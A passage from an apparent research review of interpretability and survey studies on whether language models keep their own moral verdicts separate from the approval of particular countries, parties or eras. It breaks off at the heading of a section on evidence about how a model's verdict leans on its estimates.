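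The models could still distinguish acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones, however. A randomly chosen acceptable scenario outscored a randomly chosen unacceptable one about 90% of the time with the heads in place and about 86% of the time without them. The verdicts became weaker but mostly kept their order, so other components must carry much of the information.

Removing the heads also had a less consistent effect when a model had to choose. Each prompt showed both versions of a pair as options A and B, followed by "I choose Option". The models usually picked the better version, and removing the heads reduced this preference by 24% on moral pairs. But the reduction was larger than that from removing any of the random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. So in some models, an edit to this circuit could change how the model labels an act with little effect on what it chooses.

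### Information about the kind of standard

The models represent which kind of standard applies. When they completed "is a matter of" after a few examples, they chose the word for the annotators' category, such as "ethics", "manners" or "safety", 81 to 92% of the time.

This result could reflect the topic of the phrase, so the team wrote 23 matched cases in which only the person at risk changed. In one case, a driver sets off without fastening either a child's seatbelt, which is a moral matter, or their own, which is a prudential one. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version 90% of the time.

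But this information has little effect on the verdict. In the eight smallest models, the team estimated which direction in the hidden states makes a model more likely to produce words such as "morality", then removed it. This caused the drop mentioned earlier, of 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. A gap of 0.60, for example, would fall to between 0.53 and 0.59. The preference on pairs about other norms fell by about half as much or not at all, so the small effect is fairly specific to morality.

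Information about whose standard applies would need a much larger effect. If a model calls child labour wrong but reports that mill owners found it acceptable, mentioning the owners has to reverse the answer, and a change of a few per cent couldn't do that. The models may represent the distinction between moral and prudential judgments quite differently from the distinction between their own standards and the mill owners'.

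The team also used sparse autoencoders to find features that seemed to distinguish moral from neutral prompts, but most of these features detected the word "morally". When a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", these features were 70 to 99% as active as for a moral phrase. A feature that seems to represent the mill owners' approval could likewise be detecting the word "approved".

### Six moral foundations

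In psychology, moral foundations theory holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models were open OLMo models with no assistant training. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one matched for topic and length.

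The six directions were distinct but related. In the smallest model, their average cosine was about 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the layer. Six probes for other properties, such as sentiment, tense and grammaticality, had an average cosine of 0.013. If the six moral directions share one component equally, a cosine of 0.26 means this component accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length, and the remaining 74% differs between the foundations.

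The probes had learned only to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, so the shared component need not be a general sense of right and wrong. A probe could give the same reading for comforting a child as for mocking one. The component may also reflect emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would rule this out. The study includes some interventions on the directions but doesn't compare them with interventions on random directions, so it isn't clear whether the models use the directions the probes found.

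The shared component appears early in training. The average cosine rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 by step 5,000, then fell slowly. These models had not been trained on comparisons of their answers, so text prediction alone was enough to produce the shared component.

The study also tested dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The two foundations in conflict, here care and authority, contributed about equally to the probe's direction. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents the conflict rather than a settled judgment. But the dilemma probes had also learned to distinguish moral text from neutral text, and a probe like that could detect both topics even if the model's verdict firmly favored the nurse.

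### Moral wrongs and broken conventions

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to the difference between "wrong" and "disapproved of". They collected about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations and about 200 more in which someone breaks a social convention. The convention scenarios follow the work of Turiel, who contrasted hitting with wearing pyjamas to school. A convention depends on a group's approval in a way that a moral rule may not, since pyjamas are out of place at school only because people there object to them.

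The team computed a direction for each foundation by subtracting the average hidden state for the convention scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models without assistant training, each of the five directions gave higher readings for posts about its foundation than for the comparison posts.

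The separation was modest, though. In the typical model, a post relevant to authority, the easiest foundation to detect, outscored a comparison post about 61% of the time. For loyalty the figure was 56%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the readings went the wrong way in a third of layers before assistant training and in 4% afterwards.

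Adding these directions to the hidden states changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the change was roughly proportional to the amount added. Liga and colleagues found that removing a direction on ordinary prompts had only small effects, which means the answers in that study depended very little on it. The two results are compatible because adding a direction tests whether it can influence an answer, not how much the answer normally depends on it.

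The contrast between morality and convention also doesn't test authority-independence, because Yu and colleagues kept the rules fixed. A direction could separate hitting from wearing pyjamas just because one involves harm and the other involves clothes.

Etiquette also depends on convention, and Liga and colleagues compared it directly with morality. The ten heads' share on moral pairs was 0.95 times their share on etiquette pairs with the word "morally" and 0.94 times without it. So models have directions that partly separate moral wrongs from broken conventions, but the evaluation circuit responds almost equally to both.

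### One signal or shared machinery

The general evaluation circuit seems at first to support the one-signal hypothesis. If the same heads help to produce "wrong", "rude" and "unwise", they may well help to produce "approved of in 1830" too.

Liga and colleagues came close to testing this when they also gave the models prompts that ended in "is socially", where a natural next word is "acceptable". "Socially acceptable" is nearly a report of what people approve of, though it doesn't specify which people. On moral pairs, the ten heads carried 5.3 times the share of random heads with "socially", compared with 5.6 times with "morally". So they contribute about as much to a near-report of approval as to a moral verdict.

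But this result would also fit separate states that use some of the same components. The ten heads could work like the value slot that Steele and colleagues found for colours. They might carry the model's own verdict after "child labour is" and the owners' approval after "mill owners thought that child labour was", while other components determine which evaluation reaches them.

The phrases can't distinguish these possibilities because none of them is known to be a discordant item. The team kept only pairs on which annotators agreed, and most groups would probably agree with them that comforting a crying child is better than mocking one. The moral verdict and social approval therefore match. The annotators' agreement also leaves the default-group hypothesis open, because a circuit that followed the approval of people like them would give the same results.

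### Prompts that would tell them apart

The same method could test the hypotheses if the phrases included discordant items and the prompts said whose standards to apply. One suitable pair would be "hiring six-year-olds for the mill" and "refusing six-year-olds for the mill". Others, such as showing bare ankles, should run the opposite way. Each phrase would then appear in several prompts:

| Prompt | What the answer should express |
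|---|---|
| "Hiring six-year-olds for the mill is" | The model's own verdict |
| "By the standards of 1850, hiring six-year-olds for the mill was" | Approval in that era, with the group left open |
| "By the standards of mill owners in 1830, hiring six-year-olds for the mill was" | The owners' approval |
| "By the standards of factory reformers in 1830, hiring six-year-olds for the mill was" | Another group's approval at the same date |
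| "By the standards of most people today, hiring six-year-olds for the mill is" | The approval of a possible default group |
| "In 1830, hiring six-year-olds for the mill was" | A control that mentions the date but nobody's standards |

The last prompt tests whether an old date alone changes the answer. It is an imperfect control, because a model might still treat the prompt as a question about what people thought in 1830.

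If the model represents the owners as approving, the gap should change sign between the first prompt and the third. For example, it might be 0.5 in favour of refusing the children in the first and 0.4 in favour of hiring them in the third. The formula for shares ignores signs, so the experimenter must also record the direction of each effect. Even then, equal shares would be weak evidence, since heads that respond to lost raffles will probably respond to mill owners' opinions too.

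Looking for the components that reverse the answer would be more informative. Suppose the model completes both "By the standards of mill owners in 1830, smashing a spinning frame was" and "Hiring six-year-olds for the mill is" with "wrong". The experimenter copies a component's output at the last word of the first prompt into the second. If the component carries only an evaluation, the answer stays "wrong". If it carries the owners' viewpoint, the answer should change to "acceptable", which neither prompt produces on its own. The experiment in which a model answered "beer" used the same logic.

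After finding the components that set a viewpoint, the experimenter could remove the ones that the model uses for "by the standards of most people today". This should also disrupt the answer to the first prompt if the model's own verdict is just the approval of today's majority, but not if the verdict is separate. The test needs practices on which the model's verdict differs from the majority's, perhaps factory farming.

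The added words could also have side effects. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an exploratory study of one assistant, suggests that the format of a task affects which considerations dominate the model's processing of a dilemma. Its measurements combined activity from the prompt and the model's reply, so they can't separate the activity involved in reading a dilemma from that involved in answering it. An experimenter should measure activity before the answer begins and try several wordings, such as "in the eyes of mill owners". Opposite-day prompts, which flipped the "ethics" direction in Gemma, would also be a useful control.

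## Probing and intervention studies of national and partisan norms

Several teams have looked inside models while testing them on the norms of present-day groups, mainly countries and American political parties. In these experiments, a group's norms often conflict with what the model recommends when the prompt names no group.

### False claims about a country's customs

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B, on 9,261 short scenarios based on customs in 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. Hosts there usually set the present aside to open later.

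Some prompts named the country, some stated its real norm, and some stated a contradictory norm, such as "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving." Three further conditions added a general value, such as avoiding offence. Two other models then judged whether the advice fitted the country's documented norm.

| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 44% | 40% | 52% |
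| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| True norm, no country | 76% | 77% | 82% |
| Country and true norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and contradictory norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

In the last condition, a model counts as "resisting" the stated norm if its advice still fits the documented one, even if it doesn't object to the false claim. In samples of 15 resisting answers per model, Llama ignored the claim in 14, while Qwen corrected it in 12.

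When the models adopted a contrary norm from the prompt, they often stated it as a fact about the country. Llama correctly answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden. When the prompt added the opposite norm, Llama said that declining was impolite "in Sweden".

### Knowledge of the country or the model's own view

A model may resist because it knows the Indonesian custom, or because it tends to recommend that hosts put gifts aside wherever they live. Arif and colleagues compared these explanations with a regression that predicts resistance from the same model's answers to the other prompts. The odds of resisting were 3.2 to 3.5 times as high if the model gave the right answer from the country alone, and 1.6 to 1.9 times as high if it gave the right answer with no country. For a model that would otherwise resist 20% of the time, the first factor raises the rate to about 45%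 and the second to about 30%. Knowledge of the country is the stronger predictor, but the model's default view also contributes.

An intervention supports the role of knowledge in resisting false norms. The researchers stopped the model from drawing on the words that stated the false norm while it wrote its answer. Llama's resistance to the false norm then rose from 26% to 89% in scenarios it could answer correctly from the country alone, but only from 7% to 14% in the others. Gemma showed a similar contrast. The models still had their knowledge of the country, but the false claim had overridden it.

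However, naming the country lowered resistance from 28% to 18% in Llama and from 26% to 17% in Gemma, and made almost no difference in Qwen. If the models resisted by checking a claim against stored information about the country, naming it should have raised resistance, so they don't seem to resist that way. When the prompt names no country, the model has no particular nation's customs to check against, so most of Llama's 28% presumably comes from its default.

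Resistance depended heavily on the source of the claim. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, all three models resisted in less than 8% of cases. When the user added "I am not sure this is right", resistance rose to 43% in Llama, 60% in Gemma and 91% in Qwen. Fine-tuning the models on the right answers for each country improved their knowledge but made them resist less, apparently because they also learned to follow the prompt. Resistance therefore depends on a model's knowledge, its default recommendation and how much weight it gives the prompt.

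A model's own view is easiest to see when the prompt states a true norm without naming the country. For countries outside the English-speaking world, when such a norm differed from the models' defaults, they followed it 61 to 67% of the time. Naming the country raised this to between 88 and 92%. For example, Qwen accepted a description of how people beckon in Saudi Arabia only when the prompt named the country. All three models dismissed some norms about gender roles as outdated stereotypes.

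The models seem to treat such a statement as a general claim about how people should behave when no country is named, and as a report about a place when one is. This resembles the difference between a model's own verdict and group-relative approval. However, Qwen's apparent verdict on the Saudi gesture was a report of a different group's disapproval. Its stated reason for rejecting the gesture was that many cultures, "particularly in Western contexts", consider it incorrect or rude.

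### What predicts resistance inside the model

Arif and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the answer began. The probe correctly told a case in which the model went on to resist from one in which it didn't 79% of the time in Llama, 84% in Gemma and 92% in Qwen. A probe given only the words of the prompt was right 65 to 68% of the time. The accuracy hardly changed when they kept only scenarios that the model could answer from the country alone, so the probe wasn't just detecting whether the model knew the custom.

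The stated norm influenced the answer mainly through a few middle layers, 12 to 15 in Llama and 18 to 23 in Gemma. In Llama, blocking it in eight attention heads raised resistance from 18% to 47%, as much as blocking it in all 128 heads of those layers. True and false norms entered at the same depth. A probe trained to predict when a model would follow a true norm also worked fairly well on false ones, ranking 74 to 88% of pairs correctly. This suggests the models carry a signal for going along with whatever norm the prompt states. A probe meant to detect the mill owners' approval could detect this signal instead if it were trained on prompts that state what the owners thought.

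The team used a sparse autoencoder on Qwen to look for single features that predicted resistance. One feature in layer 34 was active on 0.2% of prompts that gave only the situation, 12% of those that added the country, 19% of those that also stated the country's true norm, and 60% of those that instead stated a contradictory norm. Based on these four figures alone, the feature seems to detect false norms.

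But the feature's activity depended on how Qwen then answered. Under a contradictory norm, the feature was active in 89% of the cases where Qwen resisted and 37% of those where it didn't. Under a true norm, it was active in 65% of the cases where the answer didn't fit the norm and 17% of those where it did. Arif and colleagues conclude that the feature tracks whether the model is about to depart from the stated norm, not whether the norm is false. This can't fully explain the feature's activity, since it was also active on 12% of prompts that name only the country and so contain no norm to depart from.

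The feature also had little influence on the answer. Switching it on raised resistance from 46.2% to 49.5%, and switching it off changed nothing. If a similar feature activated on a prompt describing the mill owners' approval of child labour, it might reflect the model's disapproval, or only that the model was about to give a different answer.

### The culture a model assumes by default

When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues found a similar pattern in the hidden states. In all three models, naming the United States changed the hidden state less than naming any of the other 74 countries, as if the United States were already the default.

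This default consists of specific practices. The researchers read 45 answers that went against other countries' norms, and 44 of them did so by recommending a specific behaviour, such as filling a silence in a meeting or calling a colleague by first name.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, measured which countries Gemma 2 9B defaults to in stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish 22 countries and regions, then compared the model's responses to creative-writing prompts with the typical features of each. When the prompt named no country, 33.1% of responses came closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom, whereas an even split would give each about 4.5%. These figures describe the content of stories, and a model that sets a story in London may not express British opinions elsewhere.

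Both studies show that models default to one culture, but this does not establish that they judge right and wrong by its standards. A model that assumes a party takes place in the United States will give American advice about gifts, even if it would not call other customs wrong. An experimenter could test for this kind of judgment by specifying the place but not the standard, for example by asking whether a practice in Indonesia is wrong. If the model still applied American standards, its default would affect its moral judgments as well as the location it assumes.

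### Adding a culture to the hidden states

GPT-4o gives the colour of a pumpkin as orange when asked in Japanese, but as green when the question specifies Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model can have learned a local fact without giving it by default.

They then tried to supply the missing context inside Gemma 2 9B. They averaged the hidden states for prompts that included a phrase such as "I live in Turkey" and subtracted the average for the same prompts without it. Adding the resulting culture vector made the model answer more like a local. On questions about cities, the vector raised the share of local answers from 43% to 80%, while stating the country in the prompt raised it to 100%. A vector found using only personal names also raised the share for cities,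 to 67%.

A more general vector also worked to some extent. The team averaged the vectors for every country except the one under test, then added the result to prompts in that country's language. For Russia, the share of local answers rose from 55% to 69%. Since the average excluded Russia's own vector, the Russian prompt presumably supplied the country and the vector made the model take more account of it. This resembles the division between routers and a value slot that Steele and colleagues found for belief.

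It isn't clear that the same vector would change a moral verdict. The questions mostly concerned names, cities and cultural facts, and they often implied a location, as in "A common name here is". A model's answer can change from George to Sergey without any change in its moral verdicts. Khanuja and colleagues also steered Gemma towards particular cultures, and judges more often preferred the steered stories to those from prompts that named the country. That comparison also tested cultural content rather than moral verdicts.

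### Steering along party lines

Experiments on political opinion come closer to testing moral verdicts. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The layer 18 probe gave a Republican's tweet a higher score than a Democrat's about 94% of the time. Tam then shifted the hidden states along that probe's direction while the model completed 150 prompts.

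Steering often changed the political slant of the model's completions. Given "Medicare for All would", the model described comprehensive insurance and "a more equitable and effective way to provide healthcare" when steered left, and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. The intervention also affected answers to some questions that weren't openly political. Asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered left and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on cars didn't change.

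The direction encodes more than approval, though. The "nightmare" line came with an invented quotation from a Republican congressman. For "Repealing Obamacare would", the model opposed repeal either way, but it quoted a Democratic senator when steered left and cited medical associations when steered right. The completions may therefore imitate partisan writers rather than express a change in the assistant's own verdict. Subtracting the direction also didn't consistently produce neutral answers.

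Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, more directly tested the opinions a model gives as its own. They used statements labelled liberal or conservative to find directions in the same Llama model, then steered 256 attention heads while it answered the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. In English, steering moved the answers towards the chosen ideology with all 11 wordings of the prompt, including "What is your opinion on the following proposition".

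The same directions, derived from English, also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but steering could damage the model's ability to answer. In one Turkish test, an average of about 33 of the 62 propositions got no usable answer.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had used a related method in *Linear representations of political perspective emerge in large language models*, steering attention heads along directions from linear probes. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, this shifted the models' ideology on DW-NOMINATE, a scale that places American lawmakers between liberal and conservative. So this intervention also affected the positions a model expressed, not just its descriptions of what liberals and conservatives believe.

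Tam didn't ask the steered model what each party thinks of Medicare for All, and the Political Compass questions elicit only the model's own opinion, so neither tests the approval the model attributes to others. An experimenter could test this by steering the model toward the political right and then asking what most Democrats think of the policy. If the direction only makes the model speak as a Republican, the model should still answer that most Democrats support it, but that answer should shift if the direction changes an approval signal that the model uses both for its own opinion and for the views it attributes to others.

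The experimenter should also test individual issues, since a left–right direction combines many disagreements. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses separately learned directions for different political dimensions. A direction specific to health care would make it easier to tell a change in approval from a general change of voice.

### One morality probe under two parties

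*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about a switchable signal. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee trained classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, using 8,000 ordinary actions in matched pairs. In one pair, the speaker either tells a supervisor truthfully that they are too sick to work or lies about being sick. The prompts gave the model no character to play, and the classifiers learned to distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

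The team then tested 300 actions on contested topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. They instructed the model to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican" and kept the classifiers unchanged. For actions that conservatives were expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal instruction and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of classifier. Actions expected to appeal to liberals moved towards "unacceptable" under the conservative instruction. On ordinary actions, the classifiers stayed highly accurate under both instructions.

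The one-signal hypothesis predicts this result. The same direction seems to represent approval by whichever party the model is speaking for. Only the contested actions are discordant items here, so the stability on ordinary actions isn't evidence against the hypothesis. Even for the contested actions, the expected party positions came from a language model instead of a survey.

But the result doesn't rule out separate states. Like the "opposite day" instruction, a party role changes the expected answer, so the classifiers may be detecting that answer instead of the model's verdict.

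The same study gives another reason for caution, because its truth classifiers also changed their readings on contested facts, such as claims about election fraud. If a changed reading proved that a model had only one approval signal, it would also prove that the model had only one signal for what somebody believes and what is true. But Steele and colleagues found separate routers for the two, so a fixed probe's reading can change even in a system that keeps two viewpoints apart.

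An experimenter could test whether the model's usual verdict persists during the role by training a new probe under all the instructions, as Lampinen and colleagues did for factuality, and using the answers the model gives without a role as labels. If the probe succeeded on new topics, that would suggest the usual verdict is still readable when the model plays a conservative. Replacing "Respond as a conservative" with "Describe what conservatives think" would also help, because the model would then be reporting a view instead of playing a role.

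The readings taken without a role are consistent with the model judging by a default group's norms. Liberal Americans are an obvious candidate, because the classifiers labeled nearly all of the liberal actions acceptable, the model itself tended to endorse liberal positions, and the models' etiquette was American. But a model that judges wrongness separately from any group's approval could also agree with liberals on most of these topics, so agreement alone can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

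The model shares many liberal verdicts by default, but it does not associate "liberal" with "good" as it does in the liberal role. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on two scales, from conservative to liberal and from bad to good. In the liberal role, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. In the conservative role, the relationship reversed and was about as strong. With no role, the correlation was only 0.02.

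A default group would need to hold that same combination of views. It could be the annotators who compared the assistant's answers, but all eight models in the study had already received assistant training. Running the same classifiers on a model before and after that training could show how much of the liberal lean came from it.

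## Comparisons with opinion surveys across countries and years

A model can distinguish what people in a country approve of from its own moral judgments only if it can accurately report what they approve of. If its answers about Nigerians only repeated its own judgments, it would not be making that distinction. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's answers with responses to opinion surveys.

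Most studies use one of two surveys. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries to rate acts such as divorce and bribery on a ten-point scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". A 2013 Pew Research Center survey asked whether eight practices, including gambling and abortion, were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

### Scoring a sentence about a country

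Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is" and compared the probabilities of two opposite endings, such as "right" and "wrong". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over five pairs of endings. If "right" has a probability of 2% and "wrong" 8%, the logarithm for that pair is ln(0.25), or about −1.4. They correlated the scores with the average survey answers for 1,028 combinations of country and practice from the World Values Survey and 312 from Pew.

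Scores from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had a correlation of 0.41 with answers to the World Values Survey and 0.50 with answers to Pew's survey. The correlation was 0.85 when the prompt named no country and the comparison was with ratings of 100 items by 234 people Schramowski and colleagues had recruited online. Part of this gap reflects how poorly the models capture other cultures' views, since their scores were more accurate for rich Western countries than for the rest. The items also differ, because the online raters judged many clear cases, such as killing people, while the surveys cover contested ones.

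GPT-3's correlation with the surveys depended heavily on differences between the practices being rated. When the prompts left out the country, its scores still correlated with the countries' answers at 0.35 on the World Values Survey and 0.34 on Pew. Naming the country added only 0.06 and 0.16, respectively. A model that repeated its own verdict for every country could get a respectable correlation, because some practices are less popular than others nearly everywhere. A stricter test would take one practice at a time and correlate the model's scores with the survey across countries, so that a model that gave every country the same answer would get no credit.

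The wording "In Egypt getting a divorce is wrong" is also ambiguous, because it can be read as a report of what Egyptians believe or as a condemnation of divorces in Egypt. Confusing the two is the kind of slip Williams described. Ramezani and Xu also tried "People in Egypt believe getting a divorce is wrong", which can only be read as a report. With this wording, GPT-3's correlation fell to 0.08 on the World Values Survey but rose slightly to 0.54 on Pew, so one template isn't enough to measure what a model has learned.

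Another of their experiments bears more directly on separation. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller model, on sentences built from real survey answers, such as "A person in Egypt believes getting a divorce is not justifiable". Its correlation with the World Values Survey rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic it hadn't seen. But on prompts that named no country, its correlation with the online raters fell from 0.80 to 0.71. This looks like leakage from what the model learned about other people's opinions into its judgments when no country is named. However, any narrow training might have had a similar effect on so small a model, and the study has no comparison with training on something unrelated to morals.

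### Newer models

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with about 20 models.

| Model and prompt | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no country | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3, "In Egypt…" | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, "People in Egypt believe…" | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
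| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |

The differences between models are hard to interpret, because the study asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for a rating between −1 and 1 but scored the open models by the probabilities of words. Llama 3.3 70B's score of 0.04 probably understates its knowledge. When *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) asked it and other models directly for the percentage of a country's people who would choose each answer, the models could often predict a country's attitudes at a single point in time.

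Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, also asked for percentages, and tested four more recent models: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. They used ten World Values Survey questions to place 40 countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When the prompt named a country, the models placed it 0.15 to 0.24 units from its real position. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", their answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' positions, which is less accurate than always guessing the centre. These models clearly don't give one default answer for every country.

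This accuracy shows that the models have roughly correct information about what people in each country value, but it doesn't show how they store it. A model could answer correctly with separate states or with a single approval signal that reflects Nigerian views whenever the prompt mentions Nigeria. A model may also have memorised some of the answers. GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from the Pew survey's website, though Ramezani and Xu found that its ratings differed from the published ones. Wrong answers are also inconclusive because, as Daryani and colleagues point out, a model may have information that a simple prompt doesn't elicit.

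The language of a prompt can also hint at a group without naming it. If models took their viewpoint from this hint, a question in Hindi should get a verdict closer to those of Hindi speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged. The models' verdicts changed with the language, but not towards the speakers' own. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with native speakers was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. This is some evidence against the idea that models adopt the viewpoint of a language's speakers, although they may just understand Hindi less well.

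### Filling in fifty years of American opinion

Surveys can also test era-relative approval. The General Social Survey has asked Americans for their opinions since 1972, but most of its questions appear in only one or two years. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, built a system to fill in the missing answers. It represents each answer with three lists of 50 numbers:

- For the question, a small open language model called Alpaca-7B reads the wording, and a trained layer compresses its hidden state.
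- For the respondent, the list starts out random, and training adjusts it until people who answer alike have similar lists.
- For the year, the system learns a list in the same way.

Further layers combine the three lists and output the probability that a given person agreed with a given statement in a given year. The paper's current version covers 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions, up to 2021.

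Kim and Lee hid some of the real survey answers and checked whether the system could recover them. When they hid scattered answers, the system gave a randomly chosen "agree" answer a higher probability of agreement than a randomly chosen "disagree" answer 87% of the time. The figure was 86% when they hid every answer to a question in a given year, but 70% for questions the system had never seen answered. The system's estimate of the share of the public that agreed was within five percentage points of the real share 74% of the time for hidden years, but 17.5% of the time for unseen questions.

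For years before the survey's own data begin in 2006, the system's estimates of support for same-sex couples' right to marry also closely matched other organisations' polls, which go back to 1992. The archive that holds those polls starts in 1935, which is early enough for a rough check on a model trained on text up to 1930 but a century too late to cover the mill owners' views.

These results reveal little about how the language model represents approval in a given era, because Alpaca never receives the year. The system learns what the 1970s were like from other survey answers given in the 1970s. It did worst on unseen questions, which depend most on what the language model knows. Scrambling the lists for the years barely reduced the system's accuracy, perhaps because each respondent was surveyed in only one year, so the respondent's list already reflects the period.

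Kim and Lee later tested GPT-4o without special training. Given a 2018 respondent's background and ten related answers, it predicted 70% of answers correctly. Their own system correctly predicted 79% of scattered hidden answers and 67% of answers to questions it had not seen.

### The same question in two different years

*ChronoCulture* directly tests whether models can use a date when predicting survey answers. It contains 10,360 pairs of survey results. Each pair covers the same question and country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. Canadian attitudes to abortion, for example, changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 70B predicted almost the same answers for both years.

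This was typical of all six models, including GPT-5.4. Saha and colleagues dropped the quarter of cases that each model predicted worst when no year was given, to avoid testing the models on countries they had no information about. Among the remaining pairs in which opinion had shifted, both predictions were closer to the same year's real answers in 80 to 87% of pairs, and each was closer to its own year's answers in only 9 to 15%. Adding the year to the prompt improved 20 to 44% of predictions and worsened a similar share, though naming the older year helped when opinion had changed a lot.

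The models got the direction of large shifts in attitudes to family and life priorities right 82 to 94% of the time, but only about half the time for democracy and social inequality. Daryani and colleagues found similarly mixed results on their map. In the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, the models captured 45 to 68% of the distance. Six other countries had reversed course, and the four models reproduced these reversals convincingly in only 4 of 24 cases.

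Most countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values over the period, so a model could get the general direction right by predicting that every country becomes more liberal. To test for this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the order of each model's predicted steps, which should make the predictions worse if they reflect when each country changed. Only Gemini passed this test in every version of the analysis. Some models may therefore estimate past approval by adjusting their estimates of present approval, instead of using information about what people thought at the time. Their past estimates would then depend on their present ones, even if neither depended on the model's own verdict.

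### Errors that lean towards the verdict

A model's errors about a group's opinions may be more informative than its correct answers. Suppose a model rates divorce as more acceptable than people in some country do. If its own verdict affects its reports of their opinions, it should overestimate how many of them accept divorce. It should also underestimate their approval of a practice that it rates more harshly than they do. If its verdicts and reports don't affect each other, its errors should be unrelated to its verdicts.

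Let *s* be the country's approval in the survey, *v* the model's own verdict and *m* its estimate of the country's approval, all from −1 to +1. Then

lean = (*m* − *s*) ÷ (*v* − *s*)

A lean of 0 means the model's verdict doesn't pull its estimate of the country's rating, and a lean of 1 means the estimate equals the verdict. If a country rates divorce at −0.4, the model's verdict is +0.6 and its estimate is −0.2, then the estimate is off by 0.2. The country's rating and the verdict are 1.0 apart, so the lean is 0.2. The test needs practices that the model rates lower than the country does, as well as ones it rates higher. Otherwise, a general tendency to overestimate approval would look like a lean.

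A model's ignorance can also look like a lean toward its own verdict. If three countries rate divorce at −0.6, 0 and +0.6, a model that knows nothing about them might guess 0 each time. Its errors are then +0.6, 0 and −0.6. If its own verdict is +0.2, the distances from the countries' ratings to that verdict are +0.8, +0.2 and −0.4. The errors correlate perfectly with the distances, although the model didn't use its verdict to make the guesses.

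Comparing two models on the same country avoids this problem. If each model's estimate is a mixture, *m* = (1 − λ)*s* + λ*v*, where λ is the lean, subtracting one from the other removes the survey:

*m*₁ − *m*₂ = λ(*v*₁ − *v*₂)

If one model's verdict on euthanasia is 0.5 higher than another's, and its estimate of Polish approval is 0.1 higher, the lean is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The estimates also contain other errors, so an experimenter would average over many countries and practices. This comparison can't rule out that the two models learned different things about Poland.

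### Evidence on the lean so far

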